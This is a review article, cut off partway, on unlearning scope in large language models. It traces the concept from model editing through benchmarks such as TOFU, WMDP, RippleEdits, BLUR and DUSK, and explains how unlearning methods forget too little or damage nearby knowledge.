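# Unlearning scope in large language models: forgetting a target while keeping nearby knowledge

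## What unlearning scope means and where the idea came from (2022 to 2024)

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, called the *target*. In a large language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots, the target can be one person's private details, the text of a novel, or a body of expertise such as how to engineer a virus. Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers asked what deletion could mean for a model that had already learned from that data. Copyright disputes and worries about weapons later became further reasons to study unlearning.

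A model that replies "I don't know" to every question has lost the target along with everything else, so the difficulty is limiting what the model forgets. *Unlearning scope* is the set of all inputs on which the model's behavior should change. Inputs in that set are *in-scope*, and inputs on which behavior should stay the same are *out-of-scope*. *Under-forgetting* means that the model still produces the target in response to some in-scope inputs, and *over-forgetting* means that it loses or refuses to give out-of-scope knowledge.

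### Retraining, and the cheaper substitutes

The cleanest way to make a model forget some documents is to discard the model and train a new one without them. The documents then cannot have shaped the new model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this exact unlearning, or the gold standard, but it is rarely practical. In their survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that retraining takes enormous computing power and the entire original training set, and would have to be repeated for every new deletion request. Often nobody can find all the documents that contain the unwanted content.

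Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made the ideal practical on a small scale by inventing the data. They used the language model GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, trained existing models further on all of them, and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are invented, a copy of the original model trained further on only the remaining authors has no information about the removed ones, so it can serve as a reference. Even when only two authors were removed, a statistical test could distinguish this reference from the models produced by each of the four basic unlearning methods in the study.

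For real data, developers mostly adjust the existing model with a short round of extra training. They need two collections of examples: a *forget set* that represents the target, and a *retain set* that represents what the model must keep. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

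Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets, and ℓ is the prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given response to the input x. The response y_f is the one the developer wants after unlearning, such as a refusal. The number λ sets how much weight the retain set gets, and λ = 0 means there is no retain set. The formula specifies behavior only on the examples. The problem of scope arises on all other inputs, where behavior depends on how the training generalizes.

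Four methods recur in the literature, three of which are described here. *Gradient ascent* (GA) has no y_f and raises the model's error on the forget set by running ordinary training backwards. *GradDiff* adds ordinary training on the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of the same name (NPO), which treats forget-set answers as responses the model should disprefer and pushes against each answer less as the model stops giving it. Zhang and colleagues designed it because plain gradient ascent keeps pushing long after an answer has gone, until the model writes gibberish.

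*Representation misdirection* (RMU) works on activations, the intermediate values a model computes while it reads. As described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU pushes the activations on forget-set text toward a fixed random vector and keeps those on retain-set text close to the original model's values. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that this makes the model less confident in its next words, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

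The work that introduced RMU shows how much the choice of examples matters. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. They first described their method under the name CUT, and that version used a direction meant to make the model resemble a novice, whereas RMU uses a random direction. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, accuracy on their biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, accuracy held up in college biology but dropped sharply in introductory virology and computer security.

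Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected retain sets specific to biology and computing, but left them out because the method performed better when the forget and retain sets were very different. They acknowledged that Wikipedia text alone does not define exactly what the method should unlearn and what it should keep.

### Scope in model editing

The idea of scope came from model editing, a neighboring field that tries to correct or update a model's behavior without retraining it. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that unlearning researchers later borrowed. If *z* describes an edit, the *edit scope* S(*z*) is the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. For the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the scope includes rewordings of the question. It also includes related questions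 with other answers, such as "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM".

Those two questions are *hard in-scope* examples, because answering them correctly takes some reasoning from the edit. A *hard out-of-scope* example resembles the edit but should keep its old answer. If an edit changes the recorded class of the ship USS Lawrence, a question about the class of USS Sumner is a hard out-of-scope example, while a question about which continent a mountain is on is an easy out-of-scope example. The terms change slightly in unlearning. A hard in-scope example reveals the target only through rewording or reasoning, and a hard out-of-scope example resembles the target but is about knowledge the model should keep.

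Most editors of the time changed the model's weights, with no separate step for deciding which inputs an edit should affect. Mitchell and colleagues built SERAC, which adds that step. It leaves the original model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as text in a memory. When a new input arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates, for every stored edit, the probability that the input falls within its scope. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers as before. Otherwise, a second small network, the counterfactual model, takes the matching edit together with the input and answers as though the edit were true.

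The results suggest that this separation was worthwhile. On a question set with hard in-scope and out-of-scope examples and ten edits at a time, SERAC gave the desired answer to 91.3% of in-scope inputs and altered 2.8% of out-of-scope answers. The next-best method, a lookup table that returns the stored answer for any input close enough to an edit, gave the desired answer to 51.5% of in-scope inputs. It had scored 94.4% on the easier set, where in-scope inputs were only rewordings, because matching by closeness works for paraphrases but misses inputs related to the edit by implication.

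Most of SERAC's errors came from its scope classifier, which decides whether an edit applies to an input. On the same hard question set, the classifier recognized 98.5% of easy in-scope inputs and 85.5% of hard ones. The counterfactual model, which works out what follows from an edit, was 98.7% accurate on the hard inputs when given the right edit. On a fact-checking set, the classifier correctly rejected 99.3% of easy out-of-scope claims but only 70.6% of hard ones.

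Labeling errors may account for some of that last figure. One edit in the fact-checking set states that only 7 of the 16 teams in American football's AFC reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The dataset lists as out of scope the claim that fewer than half of them did so between 1995 and 2017. But that claim follows from the edit, because no more than seven teams could have made it in the shorter period. Mitchell and colleagues admit that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", so they train on examples that people or automated tools have labeled as in scope or out of scope. The classifier learns the boundary implied by those labels, including their errors.

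SERAC is limited as an unlearning method because the old answer is still in the original model, and anyone who can run that model without the wrapper can get it.

### One fact implies others

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, studied how far a single change should spread. If the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league also changes, and his country of residence may change too. They call these consequences ripple effects, and their number varies widely. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects a few facts about his family, while moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in the city, and many other facts.

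The RippleEdits benchmark has six kinds of test. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, four of them check whether the change spreads to facts that follow logically (the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling), facts about the new object (the profession of Prince's new sibling), questions that refer to the subject indirectly ("the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records"), and the subject's other names. The other two check that the edit leaves Prince's existing siblings and his mother unchanged.

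Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, existing editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Edited models had little trouble with other names for the subject but often failed on logical consequences of the new fact, especially when the subject was famous. With one editing method on the model GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular entities. Writing the new fact into the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights.

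An implied fact left unchanged makes an edited model inconsistent, whereas after unlearning it can let someone deduce the target. But following every implication would also be a mistake, because almost any fact connects to others that the model should keep. Cohen and colleagues considered only facts within two steps of the edited one, and they noted that it is unclear how to decide automatically which facts an edit should affect.

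### The 2024 survey

Liu and colleagues applied these ideas to unlearning. They objected that scope is "often underspecified" because earlier work seldom said where forgetting should end. In their account, the forget set is a sample of in-scope examples and the retain set is a sample of out-of-scope ones. The forget set need not come from the model's training data, since people usually want to remove a general concept, and unlearning must also remove similar material that isn't in the forget set.

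So testing on the forget set alone proves little. For in-scope behavior, the survey recommends hard examples, such as paraphrases and questions that chain several facts together, and it cites evidence that unlearning with English examples may not carry over to other languages. For out-of-scope behavior, it recommends material closely related to the target. Its example is unlearning economics while retaining econometrics, the statistical methods economists use. This is a good example because the boundary is debatable, as much of econometrics makes sense without economic theory but some of it does not.

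Earlier studies had rarely tested knowledge so close to the target. The survey catalogs them in 21 entries and lists the out-of-scope tests used in each. Ten used general measures, such as language-understanding tasks, commonsense and scientific reasoning, fluency, or standard benchmark suites. Five used held-out test data or the retain set, three used unrelated prompts or other questions, and one had no out-of-scope test. Only two entries, the TOFU study itself and the NPO study by Zhang and colleagues, list questions about near neighbors, meaning other fictitious authors from the same collection. Three of the ten entries with general measures also had models forget TOFU's authors, but the out-of-scope tests listed for them are general benchmarks. The survey lists the WMDP study under general knowledge, although Li and colleagues found the damage to virology only because they looked at individual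 subjects.

Maini and colleagues had already seen that testing only distant knowledge can miss the damage from unlearning. When they used GradDiff to remove ten of the 200 fictitious authors, scores fell steeply on the remaining fictitious authors and less on real authors, while scores on general world facts barely changed. They read this pattern as a sign of entanglement, meaning that the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep share internal structure.

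The survey lists "precision" among its aims for the field, meaning that unlearning should define its scope precisely and preserve general language performance outside it. This wording is a little weaker than the argument behind it, because the easy tests already measure general performance, whereas the economics example requires preserving specific neighboring knowledge. The survey also acknowledges the deeper difficulty that the exact scope is hard to determine for some targets. Part of the task is therefore deciding which abilities the model should keep, and no training method can make that decision.

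### Two ways to fix the scope

One way to define the scope is to list questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should not, then judge the model on both. The other way is to name the documents to delete and ask what a model trained without them would do.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make the case for the retraining standard, and argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for work that does not aim at it. Let D be the training data, F the documents to forget, and R everything in D except F. Unlearning succeeds if the distribution of models it produces lies within a tolerance τ of the distribution that training on R alone would produce:

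$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained one, and Dist measures the distance between them in either parameters or behavior. An input is in scope if deleting F would have changed the answer to it, so nobody has to specify which questions are in scope.

Yoon and colleagues contrast this with requests whose boundary is a policy choice. If the target is "Paris is the capital of France", must the model also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Does "forget Stephen King" cover his life, his books, or discussion of the films? Should a ban on bomb-making instructions also cover ordinary chemistry? We cannot answer these questions by examining the training data. Yoon and colleagues would call work on such requests suppression, editing or alignment, and they place WMDP in that group.

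The retraining standard can make the scope much wider than any list. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Under the retraining standard, the model must lose whatever skill it gained from those solutions, including on problems that appear nowhere in them, even though refusing the original problems would pass a simple test of forgetting. The standard can also make the scope narrower. If the same fact appears in other documents that the developer may use, the retrained model would still learn it, so an unlearned model that refuses to state it has forgotten too much.

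One objection is that no one can retrain the largest models just to obtain a reference. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be right even when it is out of reach, and that authors should then name the best available substitute, such as a smaller retraining experiment, or state that they are pursuing a different goal. This is a fair answer about terminology, but it gives little help to someone who has to check a large model now.

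A more serious problem with the retraining standard is that someone must first decide which data counts as part of the target. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that retraining removes discrete pieces of data, while many targets are patterns that a model learns from across its whole training set. Their example is Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of the character and still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, and the colors red and blue might work, but it would remove far more than anyone intended. Bogen and colleagues describe these trade-offs as difficult, if not arbitrary. Even after a perfect deletion, the retrained model may produce something similar by combining what it learned from the remaining data.

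A list of inputs is useful for a concept with no definite set of source documents because it states the desired behavior directly and can be tested without a second model. For WMDP, experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to weapons development and aimed to leave general biology and general computer security alone. Some evidence suggests that such a list can also represent related knowledge it doesn't include. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

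A list of what to unlearn reflects the judgment of the people who wrote it. The WMDP team also wrote chemistry questions but did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety gain would outweigh the loss of general ability.

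## Tests that exposed forgetting too little and too much (late 2024 to mid-2025)

The 2024 survey called for harder examples on both sides of the boundary. Between October 2024 and June 2025, researchers published several tests that included such examples and exposed failures the older tests had missed. Each team also had to decide which questions were in scope, and some of their decisions conflict.

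### Facts that imply the target

A model can forget a fact but keep other facts from which it can be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. The fact to be forgotten is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the target. Wu and colleagues call this *superficial unlearning*. *Deep unlearning* means that nobody can deduce the target from the facts that remain.

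Their definition treats a model's knowledge as a set of facts K and assumes a fixed set of rules R, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child". The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) is K plus everything that follows from K under these rules in any number of steps. If a method removes the facts U, it deeply unlearns the target fact k when k is not in Ω(K∖U, R), meaning that k can't be deduced from the remaining facts.

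Erasing everything would meet that condition, so Wu and colleagues also define a *minimal deep unlearning set*. Removing this set blocks every deduction of the target, but the block fails if the model keeps even one fact in the set. Recall is the share of a minimal set U* that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still knows:

$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}\qquad\qquad \text{Accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}$$

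The maximum runs over all minimal sets, and accuracy uses the set that gave the maximum.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model stores 700 facts and that the target can be deduced only from the marriage and the paternity together. A minimal set then contains the target and one of those two premises. A method that removes only the target gets recall 1/2 and accuracy 1, because all 698 facts outside the set remain. A method that removes the target and one premise, but also 140 of the other 698 facts, gets recall 1 and accuracy 558/698, or about 0.80.

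This example has two minimal sets, because the model must forget either whom Camila married or who Wyatt's father is, and logic doesn't determine which. The recall score counts either choice as correct. The choice matters to the people involved, because one option erases a fact about Camila, who may have made the request, and the other erases a fact about Wyatt, who may not have. Wu and colleagues' search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their dataset, and forgetting one fact could require removing more than ten facts.

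The definition also treats the rules as certain. In a real family, Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, which would make the deduction wrong. Many real clues only make a target fact more likely, and the definition doesn't specify how many such clues a model should forget.

The data set, EDU-RELAT, contains 400 family facts and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) about 100 fictitious people, along with 48 rules about family relationships. Wu and colleagues invented the data because real databases had too many gaps. For example, some listed country A as a neighbor of country B but not B as a neighbor of A. The researchers trained four models on the facts, then had each model forget 55 family facts, one at a time.

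The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO, task vector and Who's Harry Potter. The last two start by training a copy of the model on the target until it overfits. The task vector method then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter, named after an earlier attempt to make a model forget those novels, lowers the probability of the words that the overfitted copy favors. Every method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns. The table shows average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

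| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, which used gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, forgetting a single fact also erased 23% of the facts outside the minimal set. With gentler settings that kept accuracy at 0.8 or more, the same method and model reached a recall of only 0.75. When only the target had to be forgotten, gradient ascent removed it with little loss.

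These scores date from October 2024, and the set-up put the methods at a disadvantage. Each method trained on the target fact alone, without a retain set or the rules, so its training data didn't show which other facts supported the target. It removed premises only because the damage spread to other facts, mostly similar ones. At a recall of 0.8, gradient ascent on the two Llama models kept more than 80% of biographical facts but only about 60% of family facts.

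Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors generally did better on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models better grasp how facts relate, but they did not test this explanation, and their largest model had only 8 billion parameters. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) later used knowledge graphs to test for leaks through related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method that looks for the supporting premises and removes selected ones.

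### Reworded, reversed and indirect questions

Deep unlearning concerns what someone could deduce from a model's other answers. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, studied less direct ways of asking about the target. Their example is the question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", with the answer Prince William. They place four kinds of related question in scope:

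- a rewording, such as "Which person is Prince Charles's son?"
- a substituted subject, as in "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?"
- a reversed relation, as in "Who is the father of Prince William?"
- a one-hop question, which takes one further step of reasoning, such as "When is Prince Charles's son's birthday?"

The UGBench benchmark compares 13 existing unlearning methods. It scores each reply from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct answer it contains. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi, a reference model trained only on the retain set scored about 50 on reversed, substituted and one-hop questions. After unlearning with the 13 methods, scores were 82 to 97 on reversed questions and 82 to 99 on one-hop questions. Scores on substituted subjects were 86 to 97, except for one method at 65. That method leaves the weights unchanged and prompts the model to answer as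 if it knew nothing about the subject.

The target clearly survived, in some cases because the method had removed very little in the first place rather than because the forgetting failed to generalize. With Llama2-7B, gradient ascent left a score of 93.5 on the original Harry Potter questions and 93.1 on rewordings. Wang and colleagues had adjusted each method's learning rate to keep general ability at a similar level, which may have made some methods too weak.

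A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, trained to reason at length before answering, provides better evidence. After gradient ascent with retain-set training, it scored 57.7 on the original questions, 59.9 on rewordings and 75.2 on one-hop questions. One-hop scores were also well above those for the original questions after unlearning with six other existing methods. The comparison has no scores from before unlearning, so one-hop questions may already have been easier for this model. Still, the results suggest that when a method removes knowledge, the forgetting extends to reworded questions much more than to questions that require a step of reasoning.

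Wang and colleagues also proposed PerMU, which adds noise to the words in a question that most affect the answer, then trains the model to favor the words it produces when the noise keeps it from recalling the fact. On Phi, PerMU lowered the score on reversed questions to 74.0, but the score on one-hop questions stayed at 85.6.

Their choice to put the one-hop question in scope is debatable. The birthday of Prince Charles's son would help someone to identify William. But a model that has forgotten only the family relationship should still know William's birthday when a question names him. The retain questions came from other records in the same data sets and from general knowledge, so a method that erased William's birthday altogether could still score well.

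### Questions that touch both sides

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgotten and retained knowledge in separate questions. A method can do well on such tests just by telling the two sets of questions apart. To show this, they wrote a filter for the TOFU benchmark that refuses whenever the full name of an author in the forget set appears in the question or the answer. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of forget questions and no retain questions, although the underlying model had forgotten nothing.

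ECO, a published method, had a subtler version of the same problem. It uses a classifier to decide which questions to disrupt, much as SERAC does for edits. WMDP's testing software puts a topic heading above each question, and the headings for retain topics often include the word "college". The classifier in an early version of ECO had learned to rely on that word. Without the headings, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

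Thaker and colleagues then joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. They treated as correct the behavior of a retrained model, which made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. In their example, a model trained to decline forget-set questions declined both, while ECO answered both. Gradient ascent's scores on the retain questions hardly changed when the questions came in pairs, but its answers to them were already worse without pairing.

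They also changed multiple-choice questions from MMLU, replacing one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's forget set. The original Zephyr model generally did a little better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, overall accuracy fell by 28%, to near chance. RMU had seemed to do almost no harm on the standard MMLU.

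In BLUR, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), including some of the same researchers, extended this work by joining forget and retain questions for the existing benchmarks TOFU, Who's Harry Potter, WMDP, and RWKU, which covers 200 famous people. In one pair, the forget question is what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, and the retain question is the name of a kingdom in a different fantasy series. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappeared, in order, in the unlearned model's reply. The table shows this score, from 0 to 1, for retain questions asked alone and with a forget question. "KL" marks an added penalty that keeps the model's predictions on retain data close to the original ones, and SCRUB is another unlearning method.

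| Method | Harry Potter: alone → joined | WMDP: alone → joined | RWKU: alone → joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
| NPO + KL | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

Every score fell by half or more, but unlearning may not explain the whole drop. The original model might also answer differently when it gets two questions at once, and the results include no matching score for it. In one example, the original Zephyr model stated Euler's theorem differently when a virology question was added.

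The text of the answers also got worse. Hu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when the original model finds a piece of text improbable. On WMDP, the model unlearned with gradient ascent gave answers to retain questions with a perplexity of 108, which rose to 574 when a forget question was joined to the retain question. The original model's answers had perplexities of 1.4 and 2.1. The unlearned model was therefore already producing near-gibberish without the forget question.

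Hu and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test with a list of forget-set terms instead of just one. An abstract algebra question might offer "Mpro", a viral protein, as a wrong answer. RMU's accuracy dropped from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two percentage points. The suggested reason is that the other three methods make forget-set terms less likely, which helps a model reject the planted answer. Over-forgetting triggered by a stray word therefore seems to be a weakness of RMU rather than of unlearning in general.

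BLUR also checks whether harmless further training restores the forgotten knowledge. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model's replies to questions about the Harry Potter material it was meant to forget had a 0.29 overlap with the original answers. Training on text about Harry as a character, which did not contain the answers, raised this to 0.49. Training on meaningless placeholder text left it at 0.29. This suggests that the model still held some of the answers it had stopped giving.

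To explain why forget and retain questions can overlap, Hu and colleagues imagine asking a model that has unlearned bioweapons, "Is Botox (botulinum toxin) an appropriate treatment for migraines?" Botulinum toxin can be used as a weapon, and Botox is an ordinary medicine. They say it is unclear what a good unlearned model should answer. The case for answering is strong, because a patient who asks this learns nothing about weapons. But that judgment is about how people use the answer, and it doesn't settle what the model should say about how manufacturers purify the toxin.

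BLUR's joined questions test whether a model can handle two topics in one prompt, but not whether it correctly separates closely related topics, because each half clearly belongs to either the forget or the retain side. For RWKU, Hu and colleagues even replaced the benchmark's own questions about neighboring knowledge, which unlearning might legitimately affect, with retain questions they wrote on unrelated subjects. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) graded retain questions by their distance from the forget target, and found both too little and too much forgetting in models that had passed a simpler test.

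### Facts that appear in both kinds of document

Under the retraining standard, a model should keep a fact from a deleted document if a permitted document also contains it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of an earthquake that both a newspaper and Wikipedia describe. If the newspaper demands deletion of its article, the model should lose only the article's wording and any facts found nowhere else.

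Their benchmark, DUSK, tests this with 120 invented professors and five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and the other 60 appear in only one each, 12 per document. Jeung and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents, used nine methods to try to remove one of them, and compared the results with a model trained only on the other four. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the nine methods. TAU combines gradient ascent with task vectors.

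| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Shared facts | Facts only in kept documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| GradDiff | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
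| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

All nine methods left too much of the deleted document's own content and removed too much of the shared content. TAU lowered the scores for both by about two-thirds. General ability changed far less, so a broad test would again have missed most of the damage. The model trained with gradient ascent reproduced less of the deleted document's wording than the retrained model did, but it still answered far more questions about facts found only in that document.

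Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass through the data that brought its score on facts from the kept documents below 70. This rule guaranteed some drop in that column of the table and partly determined its size. It doesn't explain why so much of the deleted document's content remained at that point.

The forget set also contained many facts that the model was supposed to keep. Half of the profiles in the deleted document described shared professors, so gradient ascent trained the model to forget facts that the test then penalized it for losing. This resembles real deletion requests, where nobody sorts a document into unique and shared facts beforehand. But it means that part of the failure comes from the forget set the methods were given.

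The retraining standard can contradict deep unlearning. Suppose the document to delete says Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, while documents the developer may keep record her marriage and the name of Wyatt's father. The deleted fact can be deduced from those two premises. A retrained model would know both, so DUSK's standard requires an unlearned model to keep them, while Wu and colleagues' definition requires it to lose at least one. Before either score is useful, a developer has to know whether the request is to delete a document or to stop the model from revealing a fact.

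## Why unlearning misses related questions and damages nearby knowledge (2025 to 2026)

The tests of 2024 and early 2025 showed what unlearning gets wrong, and later studies looked for the causes. More of them dealt with over-forgetting. Most researchers had assumed that it mainly damages knowledge of subjects close to the target.

### Sentence form and distance in topic

Chang and Lee (2025) found in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* that the form of a question can matter more than its subject in whether unlearning damages the model's answer. Their forget set had 150 questions about ten famous people, such as "When was J. K. Rowling born?" They tested three kinds of question that the model should still answer: questions about people linked to a target, such as the actress Emma Watson; questions about people in the same profession as a target, such as Mark Twain; and questions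 about unrelated people that had the same form as those in the forget set, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" To compare forms, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another.

The study used four unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B without a retain set, tuned so that the model forgot the target roughly equally well with each. IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know", and DPO trains it to prefer such a reply to the original answer. The table shows how far the score on each kind of question fell, as a share of the original score, calculated from the scores in the study's appendix.

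| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same sentence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| IDK | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Questions with the same form lost the most under every method, although the other two kinds also lost a great deal. But two questions of the form "When was X born?" share more than syntax, since both ask for a birth date. When Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, those that had originally matched the forget set's form still lost more with gradient ascent (56% against 49%). Shared wording therefore can't fully explain the difference, and the kind of fact requested may also matter.

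Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Chang and Lee report the same pattern for TOFU's fictitious authors, but the scores in their appendix don't show it. Scores on same-form questions fell less than scores on the others with three methods, and about as much with NPO. Chang and Lee also report that scores on same-form questions generally fell more for companies, products, creative works and fictional characters than for people, which would be evidence against closeness of subject as the cause. But the scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical in all four of those categories, which looks like a copying error.

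Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured distance by topic instead. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten domains by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages from the same domain, and least on passages from other domains. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, it rose 5.20-fold, 3.80-fold and 2.42-fold, respectively.

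To compare runs that forget by different amounts, Su and colleagues define a *collateral damage ratio*:

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

PPL is perplexity, *f* is the forget set, and *e* is the set of passages under test. A ratio of 0 means no damage to *e*, and 1 means *e* was damaged as much as the target. For the averages above, the ratio is log 3.80 / log 5.20, or about 0.81, for the same domain, and log 2.42 / log 5.20, or about 0.54, for other domains. By this measure, the damage to passages on unrelated subjects was more than half the damage to the target.

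That result is close to a worst case because gradient ascent had no retain set to limit the damage. NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity on the forget set by only 1.05 to 1.65. At the low end of that range, the ratio's denominator is close to zero, so small fluctuations can change the ratio a lot.

Perplexity may also exaggerate the loss of usable knowledge. Su and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about the passages to test the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1% on the forget set, a drop of 9.3 percentage points. It fell by 3.6 points in the same domain and 2.9 in other domains, only 39% and 31% of the drop on the forget set. Gradient ascent had made a wide range of text less predictable to the models but left most of the target knowledge in place.

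Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage ratio before unlearning, using properties of the two sets of text. The best single predictor was the distance between the sets' average embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Damage was lower when the sets were farther apart. How well the full predictor ranks the risks is unclear. For UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B, the main results show a correlation of at least 0.86 between predicted and observed damage, but a later control experiment shows 0.59 for the same kind of test.

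The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chang and Lee had models forget short questions and answers, whereas Su and colleagues used passages of ordinary prose and never varied sentence form separately from topic. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) attribute the effect of sentence form to unlearning with questions and answers, but they did not compare this with unlearning on prose. Chang and Lee had no questions that differed from the forget set in both subject and form, so they can show that form adds to the damage but not that subject is unimportant. Both could matter. The older TOFU result, in which unlearning some fictitious authors did the most damage to knowledge of the other fictitious authors, fits either explanation because the questions about all these authors are similar in subject and form.

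### A controlled test of entanglement

Neither study shows what inside the model causes damage to spread from one piece of knowledge to another. Researchers usually suspect entanglement, but earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method while keeping the same model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and methods fixed and varied the model.

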